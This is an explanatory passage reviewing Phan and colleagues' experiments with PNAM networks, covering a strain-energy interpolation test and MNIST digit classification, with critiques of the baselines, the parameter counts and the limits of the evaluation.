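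These data are too limited to test how well the models handle interactions. They are 96 snapshots from a single simulation, and Phan and colleagues chose the test snapshots at random, so nearly every one lies between two training snapshots. Because the strain rises throughout the simulation, a curve in strain alone could in principle predict each energy. Phan and colleagues state that the experiment measures interpolation along one loading path. They also converted one PNAM into formulas with 112 constants and an error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. That error isn't comparable with the averages above because they chose the network with the lowest validation error of the 60 they trained.

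Handwritten digits are a harder test because each image has 784 pixels. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 such images, the model with a curve for every pixel classified 93.0% of the test images correctly. PNAMs with 8, 16, 32 and 64 directions reached 94.7%, 96.7%, 97.5% and 98.1%. Four ordinary networks of different sizes scored between 96.1% and 97.1%.

The largest PNAM was one percentage point more accurate than the largest ordinary network and slightly smaller, with about 213,000 parameters to the network's 243,000, counting every connection. Phan and colleagues' formula misleadingly gives the PNAM about three times as many parameters as the network, because it leaves out most of the network's first layer, which connects all 784 pixels to the hidden units.

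This is a good result for the PNAM, but the ordinary networks were a weak baseline. They classified 99.9% of the training images correctly and did clearly worse on new ones, which suggests overfitting. A suitable penalty might have reduced it. The comparison also leaves out convolutional networks, the natural choice for images, which had already passed 99% on MNIST in the 1990s. The most accurate PNAM has 640 curves, one for each combination of direction and digit.

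With only the 400 highest-ranked pixels, the PNAM with 64 directions still classified 98.0% of the images correctly, and with only 200 it classified 94.0%. A person can still recognise the digits from the pixels that remain.

Phan and colleagues did not test the PNAM on photographs or text. They suggest that it could be used as a component of transformers, the networks behind current language models, and that its separate subnetworks might be easy to prune there. They leave this to future work.
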